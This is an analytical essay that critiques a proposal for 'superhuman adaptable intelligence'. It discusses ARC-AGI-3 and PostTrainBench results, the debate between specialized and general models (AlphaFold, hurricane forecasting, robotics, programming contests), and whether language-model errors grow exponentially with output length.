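| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

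Other software can make an even larger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 percent, without any change to the trained network. When it did badly on a game, they reran the game with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which will have helped somewhat.

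A tester also has to decide what counts as the learner. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet allows general settings that every customer can use but excludes software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it. This rule seems reasonable for SAI too, because otherwise programmers would be doing some of the adapting.

On this test, then, the best models now learn at least as fast as people if we count actions. But the foundation does not count reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. People were still much more efficient when measured in dollars. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $20 at most for each game they attempted.

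ARC-AGI-3 also has limits as a measure of SAI. It gives almost no credit for beating the human baseline, so a system slightly faster than people would score about the same as one ten times faster. The designers also kept only games that people can solve, which excludes any that a machine might learn but people couldn't.

Models may also score higher because they have practiced on similar puzzles. The foundation thinks leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its first two tests. It noticed Gemini 3 using the tests' own numbering of colors (green is 3, magenta is 6) when nobody had mentioned the numbering or the name of the test. The third test makes such practice harder, because the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. But companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise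 since March came from practice with similar games.

The results have some bearing on the paper's case against language models. A small network that learned during play which actions would change the picture won a 2025 preview competition, scoring 12.6 percent on a few hidden games. A year later, systems built around language models ranked highest. This doesn't affect the definition of SAI, which doesn't depend on a particular architecture. But on the closest test available, the kind of model Goldfeder and colleagues expect to fall behind currently does best by their preferred metric.

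### Learning that lasts

A model can work out how a game operates without learning anything permanent. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether models can reuse the rules they infer from the older ARC puzzles, stresses that "skill acquisition" in ARC means inference within one task, not continual learning. The same is true of a model playing ARC-AGI-3. Playing doesn't change the model's internal settings, so once the software clears its notes and reasoning, it has to start again from nothing.

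*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests for lasting changes in a model that the AI agent trains, rather than in the agent itself. The agent receives one of seven target tests and a small language model that has had only its basic training, and it has to train the model to do well on that test. The tests cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, programming, medical questions, writing, and issuing correctly formed commands to other software. According to *RSI-Master* (2026), the agent has to find and prepare all the training data itself. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes the full benchmark, which uses four small models and combines the seven results into a weighted average.

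*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four, Qwen3-4B. The untrained version scored 4.5. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.5, and one running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8. The version trained by the model's makers scored 44.8, so the better agent achieved about four-fifths of their improvement. Its version scored higher than theirs at issuing commands to software (93.5 against 84) but far lower at writing (13.6 against 49.2). Both companies have since released stronger models.

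This resembles what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, because the agent produces a specialist on request. The benchmark reverses their metric by limiting the resources and measuring the skill. That avoids the problem with the X-ray systems, where the fast learner never became good enough. But the target tests are public and well known, and an agent may already have read how other people trained models for them. The benchmark therefore shows how well an agent can train models for familiar tasks, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle tasks that are new to everyone.

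### SAI under its authors' own tests

Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI avoids the problem of feasibility because it asks for adaptation to useful tasks, not direct performance. They are partly right, because a system that learns on demand doesn't have to store every skill at once. But Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem is about learning algorithms, so requiring learning instead of direct performance doesn't avoid it. SAI avoids it by limiting the tasks to those people can do or would find useful. Definitions such as Hassabis's also limit the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues reject them for it.

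SAI easily passes the test of consistency because it isn't presented as general. A similar test for the word "superhuman" would be harder to pass, since the definition requires superhuman skill but the metric doesn't check for it.

The proposal makes its most confident claims about measurement, because measuring speed of learning seems to avoid the endless series of benchmarks needed to test performance. ARC-AGI-3 partly supports this, since its designers did measure speed of learning on new tasks, and did it well. But the makers of the ARC series replaced the first test and then the second as models caught up, and Faisal reports that they plan a fourth for early 2027, aimed at inventing new ideas. Each new test becomes familiar, so tests of learning need a constant supply of new tasks, perhaps even more than tests of performance do. Even a good sample of games can't prove that a system could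 learn *any* human task, and can at best make the claim more likely.

SAI is therefore about as feasible and measurable as the better definitions of AGI. It would be more measurable if its definition included a unit, a required level of skill, a way to sample tasks and a rule about prior training. Adding these would not be very difficult, and Chollet's work covers much of what is needed.

### Is SAI just AGI under another name?

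Many people who use the term AGI already mean something close to SAI. ARC Prize, for example, uses AGI to mean a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. The definition of SAI in the box differs mainly in requiring a higher standard than humans reach, instead of human efficiency, and in including useful tasks that people can't do.

A commentator in Machine Learning Times also criticizes the new name, complaining that "superhuman" and "intelligence" still invite the hype that has surrounded AI since the 1950s. The commentator suggests that the term lets LeCun reject AGI while keeping a phrase attractive enough to raise money for his startup, but likes "adaptable" because it draws attention to something measurable.

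Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that SAI differs in substance from most definitions of AGI because it concerns learning, requires better than human performance, and includes tasks that no person can do. These are real differences from definitions like Hendrycks and colleagues', in which learning is only a small part of the score. A machine that could do every existing job but could never learn a new one would be AGI by OpenAI's definition, though not SAI.

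However, a machine that met the definition of SAI would soon give us AGI as well. Software is easy to copy. If one SAI could learn to outdo people at any occupation, its owner could make a thousand copies, have each learn a different occupation, and run them together. The collection would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. It would also do a wide range of tasks at or above the human level, which the paper's table lists as infeasible with finite resources. A thousand copies might be expensive, but they would need only finite resources, so if SAI is feasible, this kind of AGI is feasible too.

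They could still dispute whether anyone should try to put all those skills into a single model. A thousand specialized models might do the work better or more cheaply than one model trained on everything. That depends on how much training on one task helps or harms performance on the others, and neither definition settles it.

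## Do specialized AI systems outperform general ones?

Goldfeder and colleagues think tasks usually interfere with each other when a single model has to learn them all. They recommend building the strongest possible specialized systems and having engineers combine them into a larger one when a job needs several.

Part of the argument for specialization comes from ecology. An animal has limited energy and one body, so a trait that helps it in one habitat often hurts it in another. A beak strong enough to crack hard seeds is clumsy at picking insects out of bark. Natural selection therefore tends to favor a close fit to local conditions over moderate competence everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues see a similar process in markets, where firms that perform too poorly go out of business. They expect AI models that are too expensive or make too many mistakes in an important field to lose users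 to models better suited to it.

But nature and markets also produce generalists. Rats live almost anywhere people do, while koalas depend on eucalyptus leaves and disappear with the trees. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, whose 1977 article the proposal cites on markets, also discussed when generalist organizations can outlast specialized ones, such as in some unpredictable environments. Phones drove most pocket cameras and music players off the market, though many of those devices did their one job better. Professional photographers still buy cameras, but most people would rather carry one device that is good enough at everything. Software is less limited than animals, which can't carry spare body parts, because a company can easily store a second network.

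### How tasks interfere with one another

The argument from machine learning is stronger. Training on several tasks at once can help when they have something in common, but it can also cause negative transfer, where training on some tasks worsens performance on another.

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, *w*, which it uses for two tasks. The error on each task is the square of the distance between *w* and the ideal value for that task, which is 1 for task A and 3 for task B. Training repeatedly nudges *w* in the direction that reduces the total error. Task A pulls it toward 1 and task B pulls it toward 3, so it ends up at 2, with an error of 1 on each task. Two separate models, one for each task, would have made no errors. Engineers call these pulls gradients, and say that the gradients of the two tasks conflict.

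If the model has a second number, *v*, which it adds to *w* only when doing task B, training can set *w* to 1 and *v* to 2, and both errors fall to zero. The tasks conflicted only because the model had too little capacity to treat them differently. Negative transfer is therefore a greater danger for small models than for large ones, as long as the input shows which task to do, as a user's instructions to a language model usually do.

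Goldfeder and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models an acknowledgment of this problem by the people who build large models. In such a model, some layers contain many small networks, which engineers call experts, and each token goes through only one or a few of them. The Switch Transformer, a Google design that the proposal cites, works like this:

1. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers that represents the token and its context.
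2. A small component, the router, multiplies these numbers by weights it has learned and produces a probability for each expert. With four experts, the probabilities might be 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.
3. The software sends the token to the expert with the highest probability and skips the other three. (Many later models use more than one expert per token.)
4. The expert transforms the numbers, and the software multiplies the result by 0.60. Because the output now depends on the router's probability, training can adjust the router along with the experts.
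5. The result continues to the next layers, some of which have routers and experts of their own.

During training, developers also penalize the router for sending too many tokens to the same expert, since the others would otherwise learn very little.

The main attraction of this design is that it saves computation. A layer with 64 experts stores about 64 times as many weights as a layer with one, but does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. The router sorts individual tokens rather than tasks, contrary to what the proposal suggests, and nobody tells an expert what to specialize in. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that the router divided tokens from biology and philosophy papers among the experts in very similar proportions. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. These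 models do specialize internally, but this is very different from specializing in a subject such as proteins.

### What would count against the claim

The word "specialized" can describe several kinds of AI system. Engineers design and train a purpose-built system, such as a chess program, for only one job. An adapted model gets broad training first, then further training for one job. A model with internal specialists, such as a mixture of experts, does many jobs but uses different parts of itself for different inputs.

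Goldfeder and colleagues move between these meanings in their best-known prediction. They expect that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will not match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization," for example through routing or separate modules. A general model that failed to match the specialist would confirm the prediction. If one succeeded, they could say that it had specialized internally, because nearly every large network uses some of its parts more for some inputs than for others.

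The claim that specialized systems outperform general ones can be tested if it is about purpose-built systems with a fixed budget. Researchers could train two networks of the same size and design with the same amount of computation, one only on proteins and the other on proteins and many unrelated things. If the broadly trained network predicted protein shapes at least as well, that would count against specialization. Its success might still come from specialized parts inside it, so the researchers could switch off the units that matter most for proteins and measure the effect on its other skills. If those skills suffered about as much as its protein predictions, the network would be using the same parts for everything, and specialized parts could not explain its success.

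Most published comparisons are less strict, because they give both systems the same examples of the task but give the general one additional data and computation. These comparisons are useful to a developer who can download a general model for free. They are less useful for deciding how best to divide a limited budget, which is what the proposal's argument is about.

### The bitter lesson

The history of AI offers a possible argument against specialized systems. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods that can use ever more computing power have, in the long run, beaten methods based on human knowledge of a field. Researchers spent years trying to write grandmasters' understanding of chess into programs, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. In speech and image recognition, systems that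 learned from data replaced systems with hand-written rules.

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but distinguish between knowing about a domain and focusing on it. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero's designers, for example, gave it the rules of chess and no advice about strategy, but they trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

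The distinction is sound, and it means that Sutton's examples do not settle whether a system should focus on one domain. Some researchers draw a broader conclusion from the same history. In 2022 the Google DeepMind team behind Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm, wrote that generic models tend eventually to overtake domain-specific ones if they make better use of computation. One reason may be that a developer who trains only on proteins eventually runs out of protein data, after which more computing power helps less and less. Training on everything provides far more data, though most of it may have nothing to do with proteins.

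### Proteins and hurricanes

AlphaFold is the proposal's main example of a successful specialist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent about fifty years trying to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind contest in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. No general model of the time could predict protein shapes nearly as well.

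AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, is broader than its predecessor because it also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers simplified the comparison with related proteins and removed some of the built-in rules about molecular geometry, as expected from the distinction between knowledge and focus. AlphaFold 3 still specializes in molecules, but its developers reported that it was more accurate than earlier tools made for just one kind of pairing, such as proteins with drugs. This is probably because the same chemistry governs all of these pairings.

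LeCun makes a similar point in his conversation with Manyika, saying that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized," though he also hopes for models that can make a wider range of predictions. For fields with little data, the two discuss training a generic model on data from many sources and then fine-tuning it (training it further) on a particular experiment. LeCun expects the broad training to give the adapted model a good start.

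Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is harder to classify as specialized or general. Coarse global models used to be best at predicting a storm's path, which depends on winds across the globe. For its strength, which depends on small-scale processes near its center, forecasters used detailed regional models. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts both, along with the rest of the world's weather. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. It does this with weather data on a grid of 28-kilometer squares, much coarser than the grids of traditional models, and Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands how.

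The model has also done well in real use. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. One storm is weak evidence, but *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available guidance that season, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center and a co-author of the paper about the model.

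WeatherNext Cyclones is more specialized than a chatbot but more general than a regional hurricane model. We can't tell from its success against older models whether its specialization or its generality matters, since many of them also differ from it by simulating physics instead of learning from data. The developers' experiments are more informative. A referee for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the August 2026 *Nature* paper on the model, had asked why it needed to learn weather and cyclones together, when a good weather model could be followed by a separate step for storms.

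The supplement to the paper helps to answer this. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, used global weather alone for at least 500,000 of about 575,000 training steps, and added records of past storms later. They then compared three versions:

| Training | How they obtained the storm forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather only | Standard software found storms in the predicted weather | Starting point for the comparison |
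| Weather and storm records | The same software | Slightly better tracks from 5.25 to 7 days ahead, almost no change in strength |
| Weather and storm records | The model predicted storms directly | Clearly better strength, slightly better tracks in the first days |

Training on storms did not harm the ordinary weather forecasts, so there was no sign of negative transfer. It improved the shared part of the model only slightly, and most of the gain in predicting a storm's strength came from outputs made specifically for storms. The comparison only partly answers the referee's question, because none of the three versions is a separate storm model trained on top of the new weather forecasts. But it suggests that a shared model with specialized outputs can predict both storms and ordinary weather well.

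### Programming contests and mathematics

OpenAI has compared a general model with a specialized one in programming contests. Its engineers took o1, a language model that they had trained to reason at length before answering, and gave it further training on programming problems. They also wrote a procedure for choosing which of its answers to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. They later tested o3, a newer general model, without any strategy made for contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for simulated contests on the website CodeForces:

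| System | Rating | Share of competitors it beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with further training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, with the selection procedure added | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of an Olympiad problem. Software then ran the programs on test inputs that o1-ioi had also written, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and scored the groups to choose up to 50 submissions. This procedure earned 213 of a possible 600 points, which put o1-ioi in about the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average.

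With o3, the team generated only 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 earned 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On some problems, it developed part of the hand-written strategy on its own, writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one.

Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly object that the comparison between o3 and o1-ioi was uneven, because o3 had far more training computation than o1. OpenAI also has not published how much of o3's training consisted of programming. o1 and o1-ioi share the same base, and the specialized o1-ioi was rated 541 points higher. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a gap of that size means finishing ahead about 96 percent of the time. Specialization clearly helped, but its advantage lasted only until the next general model, o3, which OpenAI announced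 about three months after the Olympiad.

Hand-written strategies remained useful after that. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a procedure much like the one for o1-ioi to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The system generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups, and it scored high enough for a gold medal on the 2025 problems. This is a different kind of specialization, because the team built contest-specific software around a general model.

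Something similar happened in mathematics. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's general model, Gemini, reached the gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary language, though the company had given it extra training in mathematics.

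OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the general-purpose model that played ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. By September 2026, it had also scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5 percent.

It is less clear how general the model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 is. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. OpenAI evidently didn't need to build a new system for each problem, but it had not released the model, so outsiders could not tell how much of its training was mathematics.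 Even so, a model that works on hundreds of unrelated problems is much broader than AlphaFold, which was built for a single kind of problem.

### Starting broad and then specializing

Robotics offers a closer test, because researchers can train the same design on one task or on many. The LBM team at the Toyota Research Institute did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained a policy (the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements) on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations that included more than 500 tasks. They compared it with policies each trained from scratch on a single task. In the real-robot trials, the people running the tests did not know which policy was in control.

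On tasks from its own training, the broad policy did about as well overall as the specialists in simulation, but worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the data, which may have hurt the broad policy. After the team fine-tuned it on a single task, the broad policy beat the specialists overall, on both familiar and new tasks. It did significantly better on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions.

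The fine-tuned policy also learned new tasks from less data. In simulation, it needed less than 30 percent as many demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, the fine-tuned policy did better with 15 percent of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. Adding more tasks to the broad training improved the results further, whereas negative transfer would have made them worse.

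Fine-tuning did not always help. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy did much worse than the specialist, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never moved from its starting position. But overall, the robots did best when they learned broadly first and specialized afterward. This supports the proposal's emphasis on adaptation and its view that a system should focus on the task it is given, but it counts against the idea that training on other tasks wastes resources.

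In *HandsOn*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated robot hands that have 20 controllable joints each. The 50 main tasks include pouring, opening drawers and clicking a mouse. Policies trained on one task succeeded in 9.7 percent of attempts on average, while eight policies trained on all 50 tasks succeeded in 12.4 to 29.1 percent. The single-task average combines results from slightly different test conditions, but on the 11 tasks with matching conditions, seven of the eight multi-task policies still did at least twice as well. This is weaker evidence than Toyota's because the multi-task policies also differed in size, design and earlier training, and Luo and colleagues note that they cannot separate these effects.

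They also tested GPT-6 Astra, which received camera images and chose positions for the palms and fingers. It succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts. It had no training on these tasks, so the comparison with the other policies is uneven. But a model can evidently do research-level mathematics and still be very bad at moving a hand, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

Google and Yale University built C2S-Scale, a 2025 model for studying cells, from Google's open language model Gemma. They listed each cell's genes in order of activity and trained Gemma on these lists as if they were sentences. The team then used the model to search more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumors more visible to the immune system under particular conditions. The model picked silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug combined with a low dose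 of interferon, an immune signal, raised a marker of this visibility by about 50 percent. The experiment shows that an adapted language model can make a useful prediction in biology, although a model trained only on cell data might have found the drug too.

*Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses "specialist" in another sense, to mean a model tied closely to one person and that person's surroundings, such as a home robot, a wearable assistant or an agent that handles someone's daily business on the web. It argues that the most important data for such a model appear only after it is in use, as it learns from its owner. That is plausible, because data from the internet won't show where a particular family keeps its towels. But a robot that specializes in one household may still have to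 do many different tasks there, such as cooking, cleaning and laundry, so the argument supports the case for adaptation more than the case for narrow systems.

### Task, data and cost

A specialized system makes most sense when the task stays the same, data for it are plentiful, and other kinds of data would do little to improve performance. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting fit this description fairly well. But the newest systems in both fields handle several related tasks that used to have separate tools. The best specialized system may therefore cover more than the single task its users care about.

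An adapted model is usually the better choice when examples of the task are scarce but examples of similar tasks are plentiful. Whether it saves money depends on how many tasks use the same broad training. Suppose a robot needs 300 demonstrations to learn a task from scratch but only 90 after broad training, roughly in line with the Toyota results. Each new task then takes 210 fewer demonstrations, so if the broad training took 42,000, it would take 200 tasks to make up for them. A factory that only wants a robot to fold towels would do better to train it from scratch, unless it can use a model that another company has already broadly trained.

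A general model is now the natural starting point for work that people can describe in words and check afterward, such as programming and mathematics. A specialized version can still be worth making if a small improvement is valuable right away, but a new general model will probably overtake it soon.

Smaller specialized systems are cheaper and faster to run. WeatherNext Cyclones produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Luo and colleagues could afford only ten attempts per task with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 100 for the trained policies. They also had to pause the simulation while the model computed each move, which would be impossible with a robot in the real world.

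The proposal is probably right that the AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also be the one that folds laundry, since the two tasks have so little in common that learning one is unlikely to help with the other. But a robot that folds laundry would probably learn faster if it had also practiced making beds and setting tables.

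## Do the errors of language models grow exponentially with length?

Goldfeder and colleagues also object that because language models build on their own earlier output, the errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length," which makes long interactions brittle. They take this claim from the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), where he gives a short formula and concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed."

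### The formula and its assumptions

Let *e* be the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is then fine with probability 1 − *e*, and the first two are both fine with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*). Every further token multiplies the result by 1 − *e* again, so for an answer of *n* tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

The formula works equally well for larger steps, such as lines of a proof:

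| Error rate per step | 100 steps without error | 1,000 steps without error | Length with an even chance of no error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Under the formula, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. At an error rate of 1 percent, we should expect one error in 100 steps and ten in 1,000. The chance of making no errors does shrink exponentially.

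The last column supports a more hopeful reading of the same formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

LeCun's calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from a mistake. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls independence "a very strong assumption."

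The assumption that the error rate is constant matters more than the assumption that errors are independent. If *e* is the chance of an error at a step when every earlier step was correct, multiplying the probabilities is valid even when errors depend on one another. But *e* might fall as the text grows and gives the model more context. If *e* started at 1 percent and fell by a hundredth of its current value at each step, the chance of a flawless answer would never drop below about 37 percent, however long the answer.

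Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk of error. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If 90 tokens in 1,000 each had a 1 percent risk and the others had none, 40 percent of answers would be flawless, compared with 0.004 percent on LeCun's assumption. However, if risky tokens stayed at 9 percent of the text, a 10,000-token text would contain 900 of them, and only about 0.01 percent of such texts would be flawless. Accuracy would still decay exponentially with length, but more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they admit that they have not fitted their curves to data.

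### Recovering from mistakes

The assumption that a model cannot recover from an error is the weakest of the three. LeCun pictures all possible outputs as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If leaving the smaller tree means that no correct answer can follow, then by definition a model can never return, but very few mistakes are that serious. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" in its notes can correct this to 56 on the next line and still give the right answer.

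Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off track, gets back on with probability 0.2. Let *p* be the share of time it spends on track in the long run. Departures and returns must then balance:

0.01 × *p* = 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.2 ÷ 0.21, so the model has about a 95 percent chance of being on track after 100, 1,000 or a million steps. Without recovery, the same error rate would give it a 37 percent chance after 100 steps and almost no chance after 1,000.

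Models can recover from errors in several ways. Written reasoning lets a model check a result before giving its answer, though it may overlook its own mistake. Tests show whether a program does what the programmer wanted in the cases they cover. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but a person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the intended one.

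Repeated attempts also help. If a model solves a problem in only 5 percent of attempts but a checker can recognize a correct solution, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one. Without a checker, developers can have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which this raised scores on a set of school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it can't help a model that lacks a fact and gives the same wrong answer every time.

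Frequent checks can greatly reduce the number of steps a model needs. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, a model that could check its output only after 1,000 steps would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it could check after every 100 steps and redo only the part that failed, it would need about 2,700 steps in all.

Many tasks have no such checker. A company that chooses the wrong product to develop may not find out for years, and no test can show whether a historian's interpretation of a war is right.

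### Measuring errors over long outputs

Researchers worried about accumulating errors before LeCun's lecture. A model continues text written by people during training but continues its own text in use, a mismatch they call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the resulting errors and found that they accumulated in the language models of the time. The usual measure of a model's quality, its average accuracy at predicting the next token, largely did not reflect this accumulation.

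Some later experiments found worse results than LeCun's formula predicts. *LongProc* (2025) had models write out long procedures. Accuracy generally fell faster than it would with a constant error rate, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fit the constant rate on two kinds of task. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) used repetitive tasks with a single correct output. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The study fitted this pattern with an equation in which the error rate itself grows exponentially with length.

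To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

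The team then changed the conversation history so that it contained more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors there were in the models' earlier answers, the more new ones the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because the models had learned to continue a text in the way it began, and a text with many mistakes usually goes on to contain more. Larger models had the same problem.

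Earlier mistakes did not make models trained to reason in writing less accurate. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, which would mean about one error per 10,000 steps if its error rate were constant. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120.

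These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, at least if it applies to every token alike. Reasoning makes the output much longer, so under the formula it should have made the final answers worse. But the experiment is a limited model of real work, because adding numbers involves few choices and an ordinary program could do it without errors.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that accuracy decays with length, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable when a model has to reproduce a fixed text, where a wrong word stays wrong, but not when it writes a proof or a program, where only the finished version counts.

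### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

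In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By then the latest models failed few of its tasks, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

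The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This uncertainty may partly explain why Huxiu gave GPT-6 a horizon of only about 12 hours. A doubling can also be a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

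Rising horizons don't refute LeCun's formula by themselves, since a falling error rate would also produce them. METR reports better evidence against it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had failed because of random slips at the same constant rate on all these tasks, it would have had roughly an even chance on each attempt, and would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64. Length alone therefore can't explain its failures, which evidently depended a great deal on whether it had the right skills.

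### Navier–Stokes and Bun

The longest runs of 2026 went far beyond what LeCun's argument led people to expect. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a hundred years of work for one agent.

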